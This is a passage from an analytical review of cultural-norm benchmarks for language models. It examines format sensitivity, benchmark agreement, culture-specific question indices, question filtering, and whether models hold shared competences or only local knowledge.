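In one experiment, the models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four graded options. The team reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text, neither of which changes the meaning of the question. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study could therefore find that a model's values resemble those of one country when the options run from "very important"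 to "not at all important", and those of another when the order is reversed.

Another experiment had the models choose between cover letters written in different cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models for a reason before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues also re-examined other researchers' claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o showed preferences when it had to choose between saving people from two countries, but it chose a neutral option every time one was available.

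These results are worrying for tests of values, but most of them don't carry over directly to questions about norms. The question of how important religion is to GPT-4o has no correct answer, and the model may have no settled view. If only the wording pushes its answer one way or the other, small changes in wording will matter a great deal. But a model that has learned what Indonesian hosts do with a wrapped present should answer correctly whatever order the options appear in. Format should therefore have the most effect on questions about the norms a model has learned least about.

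Studies of norms and practices partly support this. Eriksson and colleagues found similar compression however they worded the question. BLEnD's two formats ranked the sixteen places in almost the same order but produced very different scores. Scores also differed greatly between CulturalBench's two formats.

Scores depend heavily on the question format, but the ranking of countries seems more stable. If a change of format affects two countries' scores equally, the gap between them is more trustworthy than either score. Researchers seldom check whether it does. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a version of BLEnD with images, was partly a response to this lack of checking. It criticises earlier cultural benchmarks, including the original BLEnD, for not testing whether answers stay the same when questions are rephrased. Myung and colleagues did use two prompts for BLEnD's short-answer questions, but they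 averaged the results, which hides any difference between the prompts.

Khan and colleagues also asked whether models could answer as people from a given country would, which is closer to the tests of norms. With their first prompt, the average distance between the models' answers and those of people was 6.14 times the distance between the answers from different countries. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced this to 1.94 times, so a study with only the first prompt would have greatly underestimated the models. Part of the remaining distance may come from comparing a model's individual choices with national averages, which tend to lie close together.

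Another of their findings applies to any benchmark. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the six. When they used one or two dimensions, the new groups resembled the original ones barely more than random groups would. This was true of the human survey data as well as the models' answers. Knowing that two countries are alike in one respect is little help in predicting whether they are alike in another, and there is no reason to expect food, manners and office life to be more predictable. A model that knows what Koreans eat may know nothing about how they decline an invitation, and a benchmark can detect that gap only if it includes questions about both.

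Khan and colleagues write that their results do not make tests of cultural alignment "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers publish their methods and predictions in advance, and that someone try to overturn the results by changing the test.

### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

Researchers often don't check for convergent validity, the agreement between tests of the same ability. Bean and colleagues found that only 35.2% of the papers they reviewed compared the new benchmark with existing ones for similar abilities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Nearly half of the definitions these papers gave for what they were measuring were contested, and a definition of culture surely would be too.

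The most direct evidence would come from running the same models on two tests of cultural norms and correlating the scores, but no such results seem to have been published. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports a related correlation for each of six models, between the model's accuracy on BLEnD in 11 countries and how closely its answers match those countries' responses to the World Values Survey. BLEnD tests knowledge of everyday life and the survey measures values, so the correlation doesn't show whether two tests of norms agree.

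A rough comparison of published findings shows conflicting results for similar regions. Models did well on South Asia in CulturalBench, but Assam, in north-east India, was one of their weakest places in BLEnD, even in English. Latin America had the lowest average of any region in the audit of NormAd-ETI, but Mexico's scores on BLEnD were within a few points of Spain's. Assam may be unlike the parts of India that CulturalBench covers, and knowing what Mexicans eat is different from knowing what offends them. If these differences explain the conflicts, the tests measure different things, and "cultural competence" is too broad a name for what any one of them measures.

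Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied methods that infer a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores. One common method, borrowed from psychology, tends to find a single dominant ability that is a proxy for model size. Large models do better than small ones on almost everything, including algebra, so a large model's higher scores on both BLEnD and CulturalBench may have little to do with culture.

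A fair comparison would therefore predict each model's score on both cultural tests from its size, or from its results on tests unrelated to culture. If the models that score higher than predicted on one test also do so on the other, the two tests would share something more specific than general ability. This comparison needs results for dozens of models, but most studies of norms include fewer, and the audit of NormAd-ETI included only seven.

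### General mistakes counted as cultural ones

A question in a set about one country may require no special knowledge of that country. Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, propose a way to measure how culture-specific a question is. A language model estimates how common the practice in a sentence is in each of several countries, from 0 to 1. The index for the target country $t$ is its own estimate minus the average of the others:

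$$\mathrm{CCI} = p_t - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c \neq t} p_c$$

Here $n$ is the number of countries and $p_c$ is the estimate for country $c$. If the model rates lifting a small bowl to one's mouth at 0.9 for Japan and 0.2 on average elsewhere, the index is 0.7. Taking milk out of the fridge is equally common in many countries, so its index is close to zero.

They applied the index to two sets of Japanese questions, with Japan as the target and 18 other large economies for comparison. JCommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and JCommonsenseMorality asks whether an action is morally acceptable. In all, 583 of the 1,119 JCommonsenseQA questions and 3,217 of the 3,992 JCommonsenseMorality questions had an index of 0.1 or less. The next table combines their results into two groups and shows the percentage of correct answers in each. "General" questions have an index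 of at most 0.1 and "specific" questions have an index above 0.5, with those in between left out.

| Model | Everyday knowledge, general | Everyday knowledge, specific | Morality, general | Morality, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 89.9 | 81.4 | 83.6 | 69.5 |
| llm-jp 3.1 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 92.4 | 89.0 |

All three models did worse on the specific questions. The drop was smallest for llm-jp, a Japanese model, which suggests that knowledge of Japan helps on these questions. On the morality set as a whole, llm-jp was about 9 points ahead of Qwen 2.5, but on the specific questions it was 15 points ahead, so the overall score understates its advantage on them.

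Most of the mistakes on the morality set were on questions that were not particularly Japanese, so they do not show gaps in knowledge of Japanese morality. Qwen 2.5 got about 695 of the 3,992 questions wrong, and about 495 of these (71%) had an index of 0.1 or less. The share was similar for the other two models.

Neither set claims to contain only questions specific to Japan, so other benchmarks may do better. The index also depends on a language model's ratings of how common customs are in different places, which is close to the knowledge under test. If that model wrongly rates a Japanese custom as universal, the question counts as general. In a check with 400 sentences, half of them about Japanese culture, the model used for the two sets gave the Japanese sentence the higher index in about 96% of pairs. It did just as well when asked directly how specific each sentence was to Japan. GPT-5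 wrote the sentences, so they were probably clearer cases than real questions are. A low index is also not a reason to remove a question, because a visitor to Japan needs to know the customs it shares with China and South Korea too.

Reporting scores separately for general and culture-specific questions is still useful for other benchmarks, such as NormAd-ETI, where many of the acceptable acts would be acceptable almost anywhere. It would show how much of a model's success depends on knowing the country. This requires enough questions of both kinds, which local material doesn't always provide. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of how models rank on culture-specific and general questions, found only 31 general questions in a Danish citizenship test, too few to interpret.

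### Keeping the questions that models fail

Some benchmark makers remove easy questions to leave models room for improvement. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for *AwarenessBench*, a large test of what they call awareness in language models. It covers 15 abilities, from planning to inferring what others believe, and one of them is understanding cultural norms. For this part, they took stories from NormAd-ETI with only the country given. They removed stories they considered ambiguous or wrongly labelled, then those that all three of their baseline models answered correctly, which left 150.

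Li and colleagues report that the 18 models they tested did only modestly better than chance on cultural norms. The average score exceeded chance by 0.44 times the chance level, compared with 1.61 times for theory of mind. But chance is 33.3% for the cultural questions and 19.1% for theory of mind, so the average scores were about 48% and 50%. The cultural score is still weaker after allowing for guessing, but by much less than one would infer from the two multiples.

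These 150 stories are the ones left after removing those that three models had all judged correctly, so a score of 48% means that models misjudge about half of this filtered set, not half of all situations. One of the three, DeepSeek-V3, was also among the 18 models tested, which puts it at a disadvantage because some of the stories were kept because it misjudged them.

Filtering also concentrates any faulty questions. Suppose a set of 1,000 questions includes 50 with the wrong gold answer. If all three baseline models solve the same 80% of the sound questions and never match the wrong gold answers, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones will remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, so a better model would be marked wrong for correct answers on about a fifth of the test.

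NormAd-ETI is especially vulnerable to this because, as Singh and colleagues point out, its Neutral label depends on whether an unseen rule is relevant. Models given only the country almost never choose Neutral, so the filter will have kept nearly all the Neutral stories unless Li and colleagues removed most of them by hand.

CulturalBench also selects questions that a model failed, but residents then checked them, which removed many faulty questions that the selection had picked up. Its scores are therefore a reasonable way to compare models on difficult questions, as long as the comparison leaves out the model used for the selection.

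## What the gaps show about competences shared across cultures

Some performance gaps remain after allowing for weak language ability, awkward formats and faulty questions. Even when every question was in English, GPT-4.1 scored 38 points lower on questions about daily life in Ethiopia than on those about the United States. The gap probably reflects less knowledge of Ethiopia, but the model might follow an Ethiopian norm as well as any other if it were given the norm.

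Two imaginary test-takers illustrate the difference. The first is a newcomer to Jakarta who is tactful and quick but knows nothing about Indonesia. The second is a memoriser who has learned a guidebook to Indonesia by heart and can only repeat its sentences. When asked what hosts do with a wrapped present, the newcomer has to guess, while the memoriser answers correctly. Both then learn that hosts should wait to open it, and hear about a host who peels back a corner of the paper while her guest is still taking off his shoes. The newcomer can tell that this is a little rude, but the memoriser can't, because the guidebook doesn't mention corners.

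The newcomer has a shared competence, an ability that works the same way for every culture, which the memoriser lacks despite knowing one culture's norms.

### Competence and performance

A test score is only indirect evidence of what someone is able to do. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, the behavior on a particular occasion. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed" still knows how the verb works. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, mainly image classifiers. He borrows a method from research on infants and animals, which is to remove whatever might be hiding the knowledge and test again.

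The second test can reveal hidden knowledge or confirm a difference. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they knew more than their behaviour suggested. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the test confirmed the difference.

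Both outcomes occur with language models. GPT-4o followed taarof much more often in Persian than in English, so its English replies were like the dropped toys. Switching from Amharic to English removed only about a third of GPT-4's gap between Ethiopia and the United States, which is closer to the case of Nim.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes three kinds of obstacle that can hide a language model's competence. A task may require something besides the ability being tested, as when a test of Ethiopian customs requires written Amharic. A model may have too little computation before it must answer, which would explain why Gemma 4B distinguished broken rules from irrelevant ones better after writing a short reason. Another process in the model may also interfere, as when a false norm displaced advice that Llama could otherwise give.

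They also think that researchers are quicker to suspect that a good score hides incompetence than that a bad score hides competence. Researchers need to consider both possibilities when they interpret cultural benchmarks. A model that has memorised its answers resembles their example of a program that stores a giant table of sums with the answers. However many sums the program gets right, it is not competent at addition, because it could not handle one that was missing from the table.

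### Learning norms and applying them

Sripada and Stich (2012) argue in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* that every known society has norms, but that the specific rules vary enormously. Most societies restrict violence, for example, but the Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America prize displays of fighting bravado. Children learn the local rules early. One study compared moral norms in Hyde Park, Illinois, and Bhubaneswar, India, and found most of the differences already present in seven-year-olds.

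To explain this, Sripada and Stich propose two mechanisms that all people share. The acquisition mechanism lets people notice signs that a norm exists and work out what it requires. The implementation mechanism stores the norm, lets people detect violations, and makes them want to comply and punish those who don't. Only the stored norms differ between societies. Sripada and Stich think both mechanisms are innate. Some psychologists dispute this, but the division is useful either way.

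The benchmarks cover the competences shared across cultures unevenly. BLEnD tests what a model already knows about particular cultures. NormAd-ETI's stories test whether a model can detect violations when the prompt includes the rule. Few of the benchmarks test whether a model can acquire norms, for example by working out an unstated norm from how people behave, as a newcomer to Jakarta would do in her first week. The human desire to comply with norms may have no counterpart in a language model.

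### The argument that only information is missing

The most optimistic interpretation of the gaps is an argument with three premises:

1. Models do well where norms are well documented.
2. They do worse where norms are poorly documented.
3. Stating the norm removes most of the shortfall.
4. Therefore, the ability to apply norms is shared across cultures, and models lack only local information.

An early study seems to support the first premise. In *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave models 12,383 questions from an American online school curriculum, and GPT-3.5 averaged 89.4%. But they use "social norms" very broadly. About 81% of the questions belong to language arts, including one where the model must pick which of four sentences states a fact (the answer is that spinach is native to Asia). A model could do well on such questions and still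 know little about how to behave around other people.

The survey of Americans is better evidence, since GPT-4.5 predicted their average ratings more accurately than any single participant's ratings did. Good documentation could explain this result, but so could the fact that Western norms are close to the worldwide average.

Shen and colleagues provided some of the earlier evidence for the second premise in 2024. They tested models on several general and cultural benchmarks and found that the models answered culture-specific questions much better for some cultures than for others. The language of the question also affected the results. Later studies confirm the gap for everyday practices such as street food. The gap is less certain for etiquette, because the regional differences in the audit of NormAd-ETI were only a few points. In the survey of 90 societies, models reproduced no more of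 the distinctive features of Western norms than of African or Asian ones.

Shen and colleagues also found that cultural context affected how well models did on *general* commonsense, knowledge that should hold everywhere, such as the fact that lemons are sour. This complicates the conclusion, because a fully shared ability should not depend on which country the prompt mentions. Those models are now old, and they may have had the ability but been distracted by the context. It would be easy to repeat the test on current models.

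The third premise is true but incomplete, and results from CultureLens help quantify it. When the prompt gave only the country, Llama's advice fell 41.8 points short of full alignment. Adding the true norm removed 34.4 of those points, or 82%. The reduction was 81% for Gemma and 82% for Qwen. In the audit of NormAd-ETI, stating the rule removed 73% of the average shortfall in conformity.

Applying the norm took little judgement, though. In the Indonesian example, the prompt includes the norm that people do not open gifts immediately, so the right advice, to set the gift aside, is close to a paraphrase. Arif and colleagues also gave the models vaguer help in the form of a general value. In one scenario, a colleague in Thailand has presented a project plan with several errors, and the prompt gives only the value that it is important to avoid harming or offending others. The model has to infer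 that it should recommend pointing out the errors indirectly.

On the 3,495 scenarios that came with a value, giving the models that value along with the country's name removed 35% of the shortfall for Llama, 27% for Gemma and 50% for Qwen. The models can therefore sometimes infer a practice from a principle, but much of the 82% probably comes from reading the answer in the prompt. The comparison is a little unfair, because even the newcomer could not always deduce a custom from a value.

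The third premise is also about the total shortfall, while the conclusion is about differences between cultures. If models lacked only information, a model given the rule should do equally well on every culture. But in the original NormAd study, the best models still did better on stories from English-speaking countries when the prompt included the rule. Some models also lack the ability itself. When given the rule, the two frontier models in the audit distinguished applicability from conformity, but several of the small models did not, so the argument holds at best for the stronger models.

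### One set of norms with small adjustments

A model might instead hold a single set of English-speaking norms and adjust it slightly when a prompt names another country. This would explain why the models' ratings and advice look American or Australian when no country is named, and why the models portray societies as too similar. Arif and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for 43 countries with World Values Survey answers from those countries. Countries with similar answers tended to have similar internal states, but the correlations were only .28 to .52, as one might expect if the adjustments are rough.

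A model that applied English-speaking manners to every culture could easily seem to have a competence shared across cultures. Many norms are much the same everywhere, so those manners would often give the right answer in Peru or Egypt.

The survey of 90 societies allows a more precise test. Suppose that a model starts from a default rating $u$ and moves a fixed fraction $a$ of the way towards the real average $h_c$ in society $c$. Its estimate is then

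$$m_c = u + a(h_c - u)$$

Its compression would be $a$, but its cross-cultural correlation would be 1. The four models' correlations were low, so many of their adjustments must be in the wrong direction, not just too small.

If random errors are added to the model, the fraction $a$ equals the correlation multiplied by the compression. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, $a$ is 0.33 × 0.47, or about 0.16, and for the other three it is between 0.10 and 0.13. On a typical scenario, the models' estimates move only a tenth to a sixth of the way from the default to the local norm, and most of the variation in those estimates is unrelated to the survey. These figures are rough because they come from averages over very different behaviours.

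Mistakes about North Korea are also hard to explain as a default to Anglophone culture. GPT-4's wrong answers about how people live there often described life in South Korea, not in the United States.

### Many separate associations

The other rival explanation is that models have no general ability and have only memorised a vast number of separate associations, such as one between Indonesia and leaving presents unopened.

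The models' cultural knowledge is patchy. GPT-5 tracked differences between societies much better for kissing than for talking, and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted most of the violations of Latin American gift-giving rules that Gemini 3.8 Flash caught. One model avoided taking chrysanthemums to a Dutch patient because it relied on a Chinese association. The gains from Persian prompts may also come from associations.

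A store of associations may not rule out competence, however. Sripada and Stich suggest that people themselves may store norms as concrete examples instead of general rules. Someone might remember cases such as hitting a defenceless child or stealing from a church collection plate, and judge a new act by how closely it resembles them. With a good sense of similarity, the memoriser could also judge the peeled corner correctly, because it is a lot like a torn wrapper. Millière and Rathkopf similarly argue that a program that adds by an unfamiliar method is still competent if the method works for new sums.

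The useful question is therefore how far a model's judgements extend beyond the cases in its training text, whatever form its knowledge takes.

### Which tests tell the two test-takers apart

A single score on country-only questions can't distinguish the newcomer from the memoriser. She would get many right through general tact and he would from the guidebook, so their scores might be the same. The table shows how they would do on more specific tests.

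| Test | Newcomer | Memoriser |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a local practice | Poor | Good |
| Judge a new case with the rule given | Good | Poor |
| Notice that a given rule is irrelevant | Good | Poor |
| Give advice after reading a false norm | Follows the false norm | Repeats the guidebook |
| Work out a norm from a few examples | Improves | Does not improve |

Gemini 3.8 Flash judged about 94% of the Yes and No stories in NormAd-ETI correctly without being given the rule, and it was good at noticing when a rule in the prompt was irrelevant. It seems able both to recall the norms of particular cultures and to judge whether a given rule applies, although the stories are short and the source of the norms may have been in its training data.

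In the fourth test, unusually, the less accurate answer is evidence of the more general ability. A false norm in CultureLens is the reverse of a documented custom, so a model is unlikely to have learned it as a fact about the country. Llama and Gemma still apply these norms in most of their answers.

### What the three views predict

The three views are that models lack only information, that they adjust an Anglophone default, and that they hold separate associations. These views make different predictions about four kinds of evidence.

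| Evidence | Missing information | Anglophone default | Separate associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated norms | Models apply them equally well for every country | Models resist those that conflict with English-speaking manners | Models apply only those that resemble familiar text |
| False norms | Models follow them unless they know the real norm | Models follow those that match English-speaking manners | Models mostly ignore them |
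| Unfamiliar cultures | Recall is poor, but models use stated norms normally | Answers are English-speaking ones | Answers are erratic or come from a better-known neighbour |
| Compression | Below 1, with a low correlation | Below 1, with a high correlation | Varies widely between behaviours |

For stated norms, the missing-information view fits the results best as long as the prompt names the country. When it did, the models in CultureLens followed most true norms that conflicted with their default advice. They followed fewer when the prompt didn't name the country, so the default has some influence.

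False norms are a problem for all three views, especially the separate-associations view, under which the models should have kept to what they had learned. After reading a false norm, Llama and Gemma gave aligned advice less than half as often as they did with no cultural information, so the false norms must have made both models abandon much of their default advice. The Anglophone default therefore can't fully explain the results, even if a model would recommend opening presents immediately anyway.

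The missing-information view is only partly right here. When a model gave the right advice from the country alone, its odds of resisting the false norm were about 3.2 to 3.5 times as high as when it did not. Success at following a true norm without the country's name made much less difference, with odds ratios of 1.0 to 1.4, which suggests that local knowledge and the use of stated norms are at least partly separate in these models. Even when they had given the right advice from the country alone, Llama and Gemma resisted only about a quarter of the false norms, and Qwen about half. To explain this, the missing-information view needs the extra assumption that models often give the prompt more weight than their own knowledge.

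For unfamiliar cultures, the errors about North Korea are more consistent with separate associations than with an Anglophone default. Global PIQA can't show which explanation is right, because its scores on parallel and non-parallel questions reflect both language ability and local knowledge, and it doesn't test stated norms.

Missing information would explain both the compression below 1 and the low correlation. The large differences between kissing and talking are consistent with separate associations. Only the simple version of the Anglophone default clearly fails, because it predicts a high correlation.

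A combination of these views fits the results better than any one alone. The stronger models seem able to apply a norm from almost any country when the prompt states it. But their own knowledge of norms is patchy, and they default to the manners of English-speaking countries when the prompt names no country.

### Examples from one country and questions about another

If a model has a competence that applies across cultures, examples from one country might help it with another. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this in the Arab world, where countries share a language and much history but differ in food, festivals and family customs. They used ArabCulture, a set of about 3,200 human-written statements from 13 countries, each with one right ending and two wrong ones. One Algerian item is about what a mother makes on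 a happy occasion, and the possible endings are date cookies, drinks and a dish called khfaf.

They took twelve examples from a single country, one for each topic, and measured how much these improved a model's answers about all 13 countries. They either put the examples in the prompt or used DITTO, a short round of training that teaches a model to prefer the examples to its own answers. They tested four small models, two of them multilingual (Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) and two built mainly for Arabic (ALLaM and SILMA). The table shows the percentage of correct multiple-choice answers, averaged over the 13 countries that supplied examples.

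| Model | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Short training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.7 | 69.3 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.6 | 38.2 | 57.3 |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.9 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| SILMA 9B | 70.8 | 71.3 | 71.9 |

The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 10% for multilingual models, but the average gain across all four models and both question formats was only 2 to 5 points, depending on which country the examples came from. The Arabic models gained almost nothing, and ALLaM got much worse with examples in the prompt.

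The multilingual models clearly learned something from the examples in their prompts, but it was probably not local custom. If it had been, examples from the country in the question should have helped most. Qwen gained an average of 17.9 points with those examples and nearly as many, 17.6, with examples from another Arab country.

Examples from outside the Arab world worked about as well as Arab ones. Qwen reached 68.7% with twelve American examples in the prompt. With examples from the Indonesian provinces of Aceh and Papua it reached 69.1% and 71.1%, compared with 69.3% for the average Arab country. After short training, ALLaM did slightly better with American examples (73.3%) than with Arab ones (70.0%).

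Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural commonsense can transfer well beyond the Arab world. They suggest that the American examples helped because many of them were compatible with Arab values. A simpler explanation is that the examples showed the models how to answer this kind of question. Gemma's 34.6% is about what guessing among three options would produce, so the model may not have been handling the format properly. Testing the models with twelve examples that have the same layout but no cultural content would help to decide between the two explanations.

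Results in the second format give slightly more evidence that local knowledge matters. In this format, the score depended on the probability the model assigned to the right ending, not on its choice of a lettered option. Without examples, all four models scored between 32% and 36%, and average gains never exceeded 3.5 points. On average, prompt examples from an Arab country helped Qwen and ALLaM about one or two points more than American and Indonesian examples did.

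A similar effect appears in CultureLens, where the models gave advice in their own words. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned them on good advice about 67 countries, then tested them on eight others. When the models were given only the country, aligned advice about these eight rose by 6.8 points for Llama, 8.0 for Gemma and 3.6 for Qwen, which is well over half of the improvement for the 67 training countries.

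The models are unlikely to have learned many facts about the eight countries from advice about the others, although neighbouring countries share customs. Answers had commonly lost points for giving sound but general advice, and the models may have learned to name one specific custom instead. This ability is modest but seems to be shared across cultures.

### From models to people

If every model applied stated norms equally well for all countries, that would not be good evidence that people everywhere share this ability, though they may well do. Models learn from text, and text in many languages contains passages in which someone states a rule and someone else keeps or breaks it. Equal scores could just mean that such passages are common.

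Gaps in models' scores also don't show how well people understand norms, whether their own or other people's. A low score for Ethiopia, for example, may reflect how little text describes everyday life there, or how poorly the model reads Amharic. Differences between kinds of norm don't show people's understanding either. The models make better predictions about kissing than about reading a newspaper, but this may only reflect what people write about.

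Sripada and Stich base their case for universal mechanisms on evidence about people, including studies of isolated societies and young children. They also describe an experiment in which 240 people played an investment game in groups that changed after every round. Players could pay to reduce the winnings of someone who had contributed too little, though they could not expect to benefit themselves, and 84.3% did so at least once. None of the benchmarks measures anything like this willingness to punish.

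A model might still inform the debate about innate mechanisms. If training on text alone taught it to apply unfamiliar norms, this would show that a system can acquire that part of the ability without an inborn mechanism for norms. It would not show that people acquire it in the same way, because the model would have learned from the writing of people who already had the ability, and it might apply norms by a quite different process.
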